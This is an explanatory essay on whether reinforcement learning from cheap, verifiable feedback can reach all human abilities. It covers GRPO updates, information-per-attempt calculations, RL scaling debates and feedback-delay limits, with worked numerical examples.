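# Limits of trial-and-error learning: can training on tasks with cheap, clear feedback reach all human abilities?

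## What the claim says and how trial-and-error training works

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The speed, cost and clarity of the score depend on its source. When an AI system writes software, a unit test (a short program that compares the software's output with known correct values) checks it in seconds at almost no cost. A founder who takes a company into a new market may wait years for a single result, and even then nobody can be sure that the decision caused it.

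Training by trial and error has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and chess, and it has helped make language models very strong at mathematics and programming. In all these fields, a computer can judge an attempt immediately. Sceptics doubt that the success will extend readily to work where feedback is rare, slow, expensive or hard to interpret. If they are right, this kind of training may not reach all human abilities. Optimists expect either that machines will learn from slow feedback too, or that skills from the easy fields will provide most of what the harder work requires.

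### From a score to a changed model

In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside it, including its body if it has one. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. In current systems, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. An episode is one complete attempt, from start to score. The reward is the score, a single number. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward for AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, as 0 at every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

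In the simplest form of trial-and-error training, a program plays many games, and the algorithm raises the probability of moves from games the program won and lowers the probability of moves from games it lost. Nobody has to tell the program which moves are right. A single game is poor evidence, since winners make bad moves too, but over many games good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses.

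*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), written for statisticians, treats the question given to a language model as the situation and the model's written answer as the action. RL starts from a base model, a network that has already learned to predict text from a vast amount of mostly human writing and can therefore solve some problems some of the time. If a program can compute the reward reliably, by checking the answer against a known one or running the code through tests, the training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

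Here is one step of it. The question is how many positive divisors the number 360 has, and the right answer is 24. The model writes eight answers, with some randomness so that they differ. A checking program looks at the final number in each and gives 1 for 24 and 0 for anything else. Suppose two answers are right and six are wrong. A widely used update, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as Group Relative Policy Optimization, then gives each answer a weight:

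weight = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm applies an answer's weight to every token in it (a token is a word or a piece of one). This makes tokens in the right answers more likely and tokens in the wrong answers less likely. To prevent large, sudden changes to the model, the algorithm limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in one update. It also adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with the next question.

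Shao and colleagues drew questions from a set of about 144,000 and sampled 64 answers to each. A second neural network, trained to rate answers, scored them. The accuracy of the model being trained rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a test of competition problems. Later work, such as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), uses the same formula with a plain 1-or-0 check instead of a second network's ratings.

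Each score counts only relative to its group's average, so a question provides no training signal when all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, because every score equals the average and every weight is zero. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) says that comparing answers within a group keeps the training signal reliable even where rewards are rare, but this can hold only if the group contains at least one success. If one answer out of 64 succeeds, it gets a weight of 7.9 and each of the 63 failures gets −0.13. Without the division by the standard deviation, the success would get 0.98. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, notes that this division gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts pass or nearly all attempts fail.

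The formula also cannot identify which step mattered. If an answer reaches 24 through a blunder and a lucky correction, every step gets +1.73, including the blunder. Only many more attempts can distinguish the blunder from the steps that helped.

### Sparse, delayed, costly and ambiguous feedback

The feedback in the divisor problem is close to ideal. Feedback can be worse in four different ways, which discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish.

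Feedback is sparse when almost every attempt earns no reward. If a model finds a proof only once in 100,000 tries, the feedback is sparse even if the checker is instant, free and always right. AlphaZero earns plenty of rewards because it plays against itself, and so wins about as often as it loses. Its feedback is therefore not sparse in this sense, even though the reward is zero at every move but the last.

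Delay is the time between an attempt and its feedback. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest that an AI language tutor could learn from its pupils' exam results. The pupils sit the exams anyway and the result is a number, but it arrives months after the lesson.

Feedback is hard to obtain when it takes a lot of money, time, expert labour or physical risk. Satici and Roberts (2025) point out in *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* that scoring every step of a long training run may be infeasible when a person has to supply the reward or when calculating it takes a lot of computation. For example, a single pass through 144,000 questions with 64 answers each requires about 9.2 million verdicts. If the answers were draft diagnoses and a physician spent five minutes on each, marking them would take one person about 380 years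 of full-time work.

Finally, feedback is ambiguous when it doesn't show how good the attempt was, or what made it good. Two competent readers can disagree about which of two essays is better. Liu and colleagues call human feedback noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, and the standard statistical model of it, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, allows for disagreement. If one answer is better than another by an amount d on the model's scale, the probability that a judge prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−d). With d = 1, about 27 judges in 100 pick the worse answer. Comparisons also measure only differences, so they can't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. The founder's profit is an exact number, but its cause is unclear, since a good year may be due to the decision, the economy or a competitor's mistake.

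Feedback on a new business tends to be sparse, delayed, expensive and ambiguous all at once. These problems still need separate treatment because their remedies differ. Easier practice problems help with sparse rewards but not with delay, and a cheaper judge may well give more ambiguous verdicts. A separate question is whether the system can restart an attempt from the same point in thousands of copies, which depends on the environment rather than the feedback.

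### The optimistic position

*Reward is enough* hypothesises that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind illustrate this with an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, the agent would have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps set up a company. Even a simple reward can therefore require almost every ability if the environment is complicated.

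The pebble example covers only what an excellent collector would need to be able to do. Silver and colleagues conjecture that training powerful RL agents in rich environments will, in practice, produce such abilities, but they don't guarantee sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given number of attempts. They also hold that over a long stream of experience "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". In response to the worry that reward is too thin a signal, they argue that an agent can use much more than reward. It can learn to predict future reward from what it observes, build a model of its surroundings and plan with it, or watch how others behave.

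*Building artificial intelligence* (2021), a reply published by TechTalks, called the thesis so vague that it was almost meaningless and criticized it for repeating assertions instead of giving specific evidence. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a journal response, objected to representing reward as a single number. The criticism about evidence seems fair when applied to the conjecture. Silver and colleagues cite board games, Atari games and robotic grasping, and concede that these are far narrower than the world an animal faces.

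Silver and Sutton later applied the idea to language models. They argue that human data is running out as a source of improvement and can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. A system that learns from the consequences of its own actions, in their view, isn't limited in this way. Their example is AlphaProof, a program for formal mathematics, which started with around 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proving system. Outside mathematics, they propose "grounded" rewards, which are quantities measured in the world, such as profit, exam results or a user's resting heart rate. If experts instead judged the system's actions before seeing the consequences, they argue, it would be limited to strategies the experts already appreciate.

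AlphaProof had immediate and exact feedback, so its success is not evidence that profit would work as well as a training signal. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL agents did not move from simulators with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards, and that new drugs will still need trials that can't finish overnight. They propose training agents over months or years instead of in short episodes. Such an agent could learn from slow signals as they arrive, and could meanwhile use a model of the world to predict them.

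According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, AI companies are betting that training on millions of verifiable tasks, in thousands of environments, will produce a general problem solver. Such a model could work on an open-ended job for weeks despite errors and ambiguity, and it would not need to be trained specifically to run a business. The essay is sceptical but presents a fairly strong case for this bet. Models learn far less from each example than people do, but training happens once and its cost is spread over billions of uses. A new employee may need six months to become useful, and a model with a large enough context window (the text it can take into account at one time) might hold six months of experience there, with no change to its network. Larger training runs have also solved most of the problems that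 language-processing researchers once considered fundamental.

### The sceptical argument in three steps

Optimists and sceptics agree on more than one might think. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. It is an optimist's rule of thumb. Read from the other end, it also implies that tasks which are hard to verify will be hard to train. The sceptical argument starts there:

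1. People have many abilities that developers can't train into a machine directly, because feedback on them is too scarce.
2. Skills that a machine acquires where feedback is cheap transfer only partly to those abilities.
3. So training by trial and error, on its own, will not match the full human range.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* supports the premise about scarce feedback by citing tasks such as building a company, winning in court and helping a candidate win an election. Each has to be attempted in the real world, the outcome may be months or years away, and nobody can rerun a campaign a thousand times with small variations to find out what worked. The premise would be false if developers found good substitutes, such as a simulator close enough to the real thing or a written marking scheme that another model can apply, or if algorithms learned much more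 from each attempt. Relevant evidence includes calculations of how much a model can learn from one verdict on an attempt, robot experiments, where every physical attempt takes real time, and the record of science, business and forecasting. Experiments with substitute feedback most directly test whether developers can get around the scarcity.

However, scarce feedback alone can't explain why machines would fall short of people, since people face it too. A founder starts only a handful of companies in a lifetime, so good founders must have learned what they know elsewhere or from very few cases. If machines fall short where people don't, it must be because they transfer less from other tasks or learn less from each case, which is why comparisons of human and machine learners matter.

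The companies can accept that feedback on such abilities is scarce and still bet that transfer will make up for it. The essay calls this an "open empirical question" and offers only slight evidence, a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it has to serve long ones. The essay concedes that this may read too much into the remark. It probably does, because trouble with longer texts need not mean that problem-solving skills fail to transfer. Experiments that train a model on mathematics or code and then test it on something else are much better evidence. They also have to show whether ten times more training would close the gap left by partial transfer, because the conclusion depends on the gap persisting.

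The claim is also limited to what trial-and-error training can do "on its own". Language models already get much of their ability from the human writing used to train the base model. A machine could therefore match a good politician or founder without contradicting the conclusion, if most of its skill came from text or from some further method. The essay recommends one such method, learning from experience in actual use. Its criticism is that current training leaves something out, which is a much weaker claim than saying that machines can't acquire these abilities.

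The performance of current systems is the closest thing to a test of the conclusion, but it is also the hardest evidence to interpret. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports the researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that gains have been larger in code and mathematics than in writing or consulting, where there is no clean metric to train against. The sceptical argument predicts this pattern. But it would also appear if AI companies had put more money and effort into programming, and progress is harder to see where there is no clean metric.

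## How much a model can learn from one attempt

A language model that learns to predict text gets a correction at every token, while one that learns by trial and error may write tens of thousands of tokens before a checking program returns a single verdict, right or wrong. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimated the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of Oxford Martin AIGI, the university's AI governance initiative. By his estimates, trial-and-error training on long tasks takes a great deal of compute even when the checking takes none.

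### Counting the bits

The calculation measures information in bits. Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits, so learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit, and learning that a one-in-a-thousand event has happened gives about 10.

GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and GPT-4 had about 100,000. A model that knows nothing about language therefore learns at most about 16 bits from seeing the next token. Ord lowers the figure to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 for most of training, when it can already predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text. As a check, he estimates that GPT-4 had around 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), which could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it trained on around 10¹³ tokens. The network therefore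 had room to store 3 bits per token, though it may not have learned that much.

A pass/fail result gives the model at most 1 bit of information, however long the attempt. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and a later version used about 23,000. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model receives at most 0.0001 bit per token, about 30,000 times less than the 3 bits per token of text. Software tasks that take a skilled person an hour or more need far longer attempts. Ord guesses that OpenAI's model o3 wrote about a million tokens on each such task. At that length, the model receives at most a millionth of a bit per token, about 3 million times less than from text.

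Even these figures are generous, because a verdict is worth a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in the verdict is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If the probability of success, p, is 0.01, a success provides 6.64 bits but happens on average once in a hundred attempts, so it contributes 0.066 bits per attempt. A failure provides only 0.0145 bits because it was likely, and contributes 0.014 bits per attempt. The total is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

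| Success rate p | Bits per attempt | Groups of 16 attempts with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 1.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 15% |

The length of an attempt and the rarity of success multiply:

bits per unit of compute = attempts per unit of compute × bits per attempt

When a model succeeds once in a thousand tries and each attempt takes a million tokens, an attempt yields about 0.00000001 bit of information per token, some 260 million times less than text prediction late in training. Harder tasks also tend to take longer, so moving to them usually lowers the information per token through both a lower success rate and longer attempts. Attempts also yield little information when the model nearly always succeeds, as the last row of the table shows. Ord notes in a footnote that this might make it hard to train models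 from good performance to the 99% reliability that many practical uses require.

Telling a model only whether its answer was right gives it little information, even when the answer is one token long. If there are four equally likely answers, seeing the right one gives 2 bits, whereas learning whether a guess was right gives 0.81 bits on average. With 100,000 equally likely answers, seeing the right one gives 16.6 bits, and learning whether a guess was right gives an average of 0.0002. An untrained network that had to learn language by guessing words and being told whether each guess was right would learn almost nothing for a very long time.

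### Why rare success stalls learning

Low information per attempt can slow learning, and with the group-relative update it can stop learning for long stretches. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, chance of containing at least one success. In the other 98.4% of groups, every answer fails and the model doesn't change. A developer needs about 3,000 attempts at the same problem for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 30 million tokens, which may produce only one useful example.

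In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 48 mathematics questions with 16 answers each in their standard training step. If the model's success rate had been one in a thousand on every question, 46% of the steps would have contained no correct answer. In practice the model did much better, and only some of the questions in each batch had answers that were all right or all wrong. Leaving those questions out of the calculation raised the level at which performance eventually flattened, as did permanently dropping any question the model had come to solve at least 90% of the time. But both measures only save effort on questions from which the model currently learns nothing, and neither helps it learn from a problem it never solves.

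Theorists of reinforcement learning illustrate the worst case with a combination lock. A lock with ten steps and four options at each has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and only one opens it. A learner that tries them in random order without repeating any needs about 524,000 attempts on average. A cleverer algorithm won't help, because the learner can't tell from a failure which of the ten choices were wrong. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses the same fact in a lower-bound proof. If the right answer is equally likely to be any of N options, a learner that has gained no information about it can give it a probability of at most 1/N on average.

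If the lock instead clicks whenever a choice is right, the learner can settle the choices one at a time, with at most four tries each, so 40 tries are always enough. Each extra step then adds at most four tries, whereas with the silent lock it multiplies the number of tries by four. The clicks are intermediate feedback, and most of the disagreement about long tasks is about how often such feedback is available.

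Real tasks are usually easier than the silent lock. A theorem can have many proofs, and a model can notice a mistake and go back. The lock overstates the difficulty of most programming problems, but it may fairly represent tasks where a model must get several unlikely choices right before it receives any reward.

### How a base model finds the first successes

A base model doesn't choose at random, and even modest knowledge about each step can make a hopeless training problem easy. Suppose text prediction has taught the model to pick the right option at each step of the lock half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Its chance of opening the lock rises from one in a million to 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If it picks correctly 80% of the time, it succeeds in 11% of attempts, and 84% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success.

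The benefit shrinks as tasks get longer. With 100 steps instead of ten, a model that is right 80% of the time at each step succeeds about twice in ten billion attempts. It would need to be right about 99% of the time at each step to succeed in a third of them. This is one reason to train on short problems first, since that may raise the success rate on long ones enough for learning to begin. Self-play offers another solution, because each result of an evenly matched game provides close to 1 bit of information.

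Training the base model also takes most of the compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek's model that went straight from text prediction to RL, used 100,000 GPU hours for RL, which Khatri and colleagues estimate was 3.75% of the compute for its text training. They also trained two models of different sizes with the same RL method, and the larger one overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. This is as we would expect if RL depends mainly on a good starting point, but the comparison can't isolate the cause because a larger model differs in more than its initial success rate.

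This dependence suggests that RL might only make a model more likely to do what it could already do. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems and compared its answers before and after. On 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, the average number of distinct solution methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these methods may not be new, because 16 answers have about an 85% chance of missing a method that the base model uses 1% of the time.

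Training can also help a model find solutions that it rarely found before. On BoxNet, a planning task outside the training set, Cheng and colleagues' model solved 3.8% of problems in a single attempt before training and 9.9% afterwards. The share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. More often, though, single-attempt accuracy rose while the share solved in 1,024 attempts fell, especially in mathematics. Training had apparently made the model use its usual methods more often, at the expense of rare ones that some problems needed. A developer who relies on rare successes to start training on harder problems may therefore find fewer of them.

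### What the bit count leaves out

Ord calls his figures a ceiling on how much information a verdict can deliver. A model may learn less than it receives, from either text or verdicts. He still thinks the gap between the two is too large to ignore. A model learns more per token from text than it possibly could from pass/fail verdicts on the longest current tasks, unless it takes in less than one bit from every million tokens of text.

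He also accepts that some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board contains plenty of information that nobody needs, whereas a verdict on whether a program works is nearly always relevant to writing programs. In Cheng and colleagues' training run, a model improved consistently at mathematics using feedback that contained at most about 200 kilobytes of information, less than many photographs. The run had 200 steps, each with 512 questions and 16 answers per question, so it produced about 1.6 million verdicts of at most one bit each.

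That is puzzling if the verdicts taught the model mathematics, but much less so if they mostly selected among methods it already knew. Picking one of a thousand equally likely habits takes only 10 bits. In one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, a standard, much faster technique. The base model had surely read about binary search many times, so training made the model more likely to use a technique it already knew.

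A score can give a model more information than a pass-or-fail result. If a program faces ten tests and the reward is the number it passes, there are eleven possible scores, which could convey up to 3.5 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle convey 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Partial credit may matter most where success is rare, because it lets a model learn from attempts that are only partly right. Whether developers can give partial credit without rewarding the wrong things is a practical question.

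Go is not a counterexample, even though a game ends in a single win or loss after some 200 moves. AlphaGo Zero, the version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games, also learned from a search it ran before each move. The search explored possible continuations and produced a probability for every legal move. Training then adjusted the network to predict those probabilities as well as the winner, so the program in effect learned each move from a slower, more careful version of itself. If the search singles out one of about 250 legal moves, it provides up to 8 bits of information, or some 1,600 over a whole game.

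This is an important objection to the calculation, because it shows that extra computing can turn a sparse result into detailed feedback. But the method relied on the rules of Go, which let a program calculate exactly what position follows any move, so it could search thousands of continuations without playing them. A language model working on a proof can do something similar if a program checks each step. A founder deciding whether to enter a new market can't search this way unless somebody first builds a reliable model of the market.

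### How fast performance grows with more training

Bits are a theoretical measure. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord looked for signs of the same inefficiency in published results by comparing two ways to improve a model. A company can use more compute for RL before releasing the model, or more for inference, the computing a finished model does when it answers. Most of the extra inference goes into writing longer chains of reasoning.

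When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, one against RL training compute and one against inference compute. Both use a scale where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor, and both cover a hundredfold increase. Accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% with inference compute but only from about 33% to 66% with RL compute, so Ord takes the RL slope to be half as steep. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in RL compute instead of the two needed with inference, which is a 10,000-fold increase in total.

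Ord's figure is rounded. A straight line through 33% and 66% would give the same 60-point gain after about a 4,300-fold increase in RL compute. But a later OpenAI chart for o1 and o3 is closer to his figure, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also reports that o3, with about ten times as much RL as o1, matches o1's performance with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. He reports the same threefold saving from o3 to GPT-5, but this is weak support because he infers GPT-5's tenfold increase in RL from the rule he is checking.

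He then estimates how much RL training would have to grow to match the jumps between early GPT models, each of which took about 100 times more compute for text training. Two earlier studies suggest that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times more inference, or three tenfold increases. Doubling the number of tenfold increases to six, as before, gives a millionfold increase in RL training.

Scaling up RL was nevertheless worthwhile at first, because RL started so small that large increases added little to total training compute. If RL compute grows from 1% to 10% of the compute used for text training, the total rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and every later one multiplies it by nearly ten. In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 for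 relatively little extra compute. By November he had changed this to "another jump or two".

### What critics dispute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, partly agrees in its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, using more inference often seems more efficient than doing more RL. It mainly objects to the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure, because Ord estimated slopes from a small number of points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. A later version of the charts has relative numbers that confirm the hundredfold span, which weakens the objection about the axis. The small number of points, all from one company, remains a serious weakness.

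Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms can change the slope. It cites Khatri and colleagues, who found that performance rose more than twice as steeply with their method, ScaleRL, as with the standard group-relative method on comparable tests. If the slope in OpenAI's charts doubled, a 100-fold increase in RL compute would produce the gain that Ord says takes a 10,000-fold increase, and RL would no longer be at a disadvantage to inference. But Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether the improvement holds at OpenAI's scale.

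Their results also make it doubtful that one straight line describes RL at all. In more than 400,000 processor-hours of experiments, they fitted the pass rate R after compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. With B = 2, close to the value reported for ScaleRL, a ninefold increase in compute takes a model from 10% to 90% of the possible gain. After that, more compute adds little. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half. The ceiling depended on the method. Calculating the network's final layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and a larger model or longer reasoning also raised it.

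So within one set-up, RL may be much more efficient than Ord's rule implies, until it reaches a limit that only a better set-up can raise. Cheng and colleagues found that a straight line and an S-curve are often almost indistinguishable over the range used to fit them. When they continued two runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Since nearly doubling the compute didn't settle the shape of the curve, a forecast over several further tenfold increases is very uncertain.

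A commenter on a forum copy of Ord's essay *How well does RL scale?* (2025) objected that RL raises the level of performance at which extra inference stops helping. The commenter argued that GPT-4 with unlimited time to think would still not match GPT-5, so RL compute and inference compute aren't interchangeable. Ord agreed that his closing remark about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence was stronger than he had intended. But he replied that most of the benefit of RL comes from making longer reasoning productive, and that a company must pay for that reasoning every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI estimates that this recurring cost, for a given level of performance, falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

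Another commenter found a gap between Ord's two essays. If RL delivered 10,000 times less information than text prediction at every stage, it would need 10,000 times more compute, but performance would still improve by the same amount with each tenfold increase. For that improvement to be smaller, information must become scarcer as training goes on. Ord conceded the point and tentatively suggested a partial explanation, based on the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1's answers during training. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. This halves the slope of performance plotted against the logarithm of compute, which would explain only part of the shortfall Ord had estimated relative to text training.

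### Cost and breadth

The bit count is strongest as an argument about how much computing RL takes. It explains why learning from verdicts takes so much computing when attempts are long and success is rare, and why RL on a language model depends on a base model that sometimes succeeds. Those conclusions don't depend on OpenAI's charts, and they would hold even if the 10,000-fold figure were wrong. They also don't set a limit on what RL can eventually learn, since cheaper computing, better starting points and richer feedback can all make further learning practical.

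Ord also suggests that RL makes a system very good at the tasks it practises but brings few gains elsewhere. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing systems as precedents. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and a program that was superhuman at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses. Text prediction, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, so an improvement on one test tended to come with improvements that nobody had tested for. Ord expects fewer of these unexpected gains as RL takes a larger share of training.

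Suppose a model passes a programming test with a familiar trick in 20% of its attempts and with a careful general method in 0.1%. The trick will appear at least once in 97% of groups of 16 attempts, and the general method in 1.6%. Training would therefore probably reinforce mostly the trick, even if the general method would have helped with many other problems.

But the number of bits a model learns doesn't determine how widely it can apply them. Ten bits could teach it to recognise one kind of competition problem, or to check its work before answering, a habit that would help with almost any task. The Atari systems also started without general knowledge, whereas a language model already has a great deal, and a small change in habits might put it to use. Ord presents the idea as his best guess, and only tests on tasks outside the training set can show whether it is right.

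## Slow feedback and attempts that cannot be repeated

Ord's estimates of how much computing a model needs to learn from verdicts don't depend on how long each verdict takes to arrive. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The FIL Hypothesis* that this delay is a separate limit. FIL stands for Feedback Information Loop, and the length of the loop is the feedback delay. The researchers count only the time the check takes, because that depends on the task, while better hardware and algorithms can speed up everything else.

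They hypothesize that longer feedback delays will fundamentally limit methods that learn purely from data. AlphaGo Zero learned from about 4.9 million games, DeepSeek-R1 from about 5 million problems and AlphaProof from about 80 million. By their estimates, each check took under a second in all three cases, while checking a program for a graphics processor takes 2 to 30 minutes. Checking a chemical synthesis can take several weeks, and finding out whether a new recipe for training language models works can take months.

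### How long a million checks take

Rozanov and colleagues give a formula for the number of checks a developer can make:

M = kB/τ

Here τ is the delay, B is the time available and k is the number of checks that can run at once. If each check takes a day, a developer gets 365 results a year with one test rig and 3,650 with ten.

They then calculate the chance of at least one success in M attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^M, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. If only ten attempts can be checked, raising p from 1% to 10% raises that chance from 10% to 65%, so they recommend using expert knowledge to improve the attempts when checks are scarce. The formula applies to a model that doesn't change between attempts, so it leaves out learning.

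They take a million checks as a low estimate of what data-driven methods need to learn. The table's second column gives their figures for making those checks one after another. The other columns apply the same arithmetic to parallel checks.

| Delay | A million checks, one at a time | A million checks, 10,000 at once | 200 rounds, all checks in a round at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 days | under 2 minutes | about 3 minutes |
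| 1 hour | 114 years | 100 hours | 8 days |
| 1 day | 2,738 years | 100 days | 200 days |
| 1 week | 19,165 years | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 month | 83,136 years | 8.3 years | 17 years |

The alarming figures in the second column depend on setting k to 1, but developers don't have to check games or mathematics problems one at a time. Rozanov and colleagues sometimes write of a million batches instead of a million checks, and a batch can contain many parallel checks. But at 1,000 checks per batch, a million batches would be a billion checks, about 200 times the number of games AlphaGo Zero played.

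Parallel checking has limits too. A million week-long checks, run 1,000 at a time, still take 19 years. Running all million at once wouldn't help, because a model has to learn from one round of attempts before it can make better ones in the next. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run used 1.6 million verdicts but only 200 rounds. A run with 200 rounds takes at least 200 times the delay of a single check, however many checks happen at once. The last column shows these minimum times.

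When OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, each training game could take up to two hours (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI ran the games at about half speed because the same machines could then play slightly more than twice as many at once. This delayed each result but produced more results per hour. After ten months, the program beat the world champions.

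They also found that, early in training, using eight times as much data per update reduced the number of updates needed by a factor of about 2.5. If the same ratio held for a 200-round run, checking eight times as many attempts per round would reduce it to 80 rounds. With a week-long delay per round, the run would still take about a year and a half.

Waiting for feedback causes another problem, which is not included in M. Berner and colleagues at first collected whole games before training on them. By then the network had gone through thousands of small updates, and what it learned from the old version's play was "often useless or destructive". They solved this by sending about half a minute of play at a time for training. This worked because their reward included frequent signals, such as gathering resources, so part of a game was informative before anyone had won. A developer who gets only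 a final verdict must either pause training while waiting or train the current model on an older model's attempts.

When attempts can run side by side, a delay of an hour or a day mostly costs money. A million one-hour checks take 114 years on one machine or 100 hours on 10,000 machines, and at an illustrative $2 per machine-hour they cost $2 million either way. Delay becomes the limit when the number of rounds multiplied by the delay is longer than a developer can wait. A month-long delay per round would probably be too long for most companies. Delay is also the limit when attempts have to happen one at a time, for instance because there is only one factory to try them in.

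### The GPU-programming experiment

Rozanov and colleagues tested their proposal on KernelBench, a benchmark in which a language model writes kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). A kernel must produce the same output as a reference version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and should ideally run faster. They used the first 100 tasks, which cover basic operations such as multiplying matrices.

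In the baseline, called iterative refinement, the model writes a kernel, sees the results of the check and tries again. The alternative divides the check into five stages: the kernel must compile, run, give the right output, match PyTorch's speed and then reach twice that speed. When a kernel fails a stage, the model also gets advice written for that stage, such as to think carefully about the compilation errors. The two conditions are otherwise the same, and neither involves training.

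The advice increased the share of correct kernels for all six models in the main comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from 21% to 33%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 9% to 20%, and Mistral's Devstral 2 from 9% to 14%. Speed improved much less. Even gpt-oss-120b, which gained most, matched PyTorch's speed on only 11% of tasks, up from 4%. Rozanov and colleagues write that no metric got worse, but their fuller results include some declines. For example, the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 5% correct to 2%.

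So the advice probably helps most models write working kernels. But the experiment never varied the feedback delay, so it can't show whether the advice helps because feedback is slow. A direct test would give the same models the same tasks, with time for either many checks or only a few, and see whether expert advice helps more when checks are few. Rozanov and colleagues call their results "consistent with" the hypothesis and acknowledge that a delay of minutes is far shorter than the weeks they are concerned about.

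Their control study partly supports the other side. The advice raised one general model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 2% correct to 12%. A sister model with further training on code reached 22% without the advice and 23% with it. They reasonably take this as a sign that expert knowledge matters most where data is scarce, but more data also helped more than expert advice on a task they had chosen for its slow feedback.

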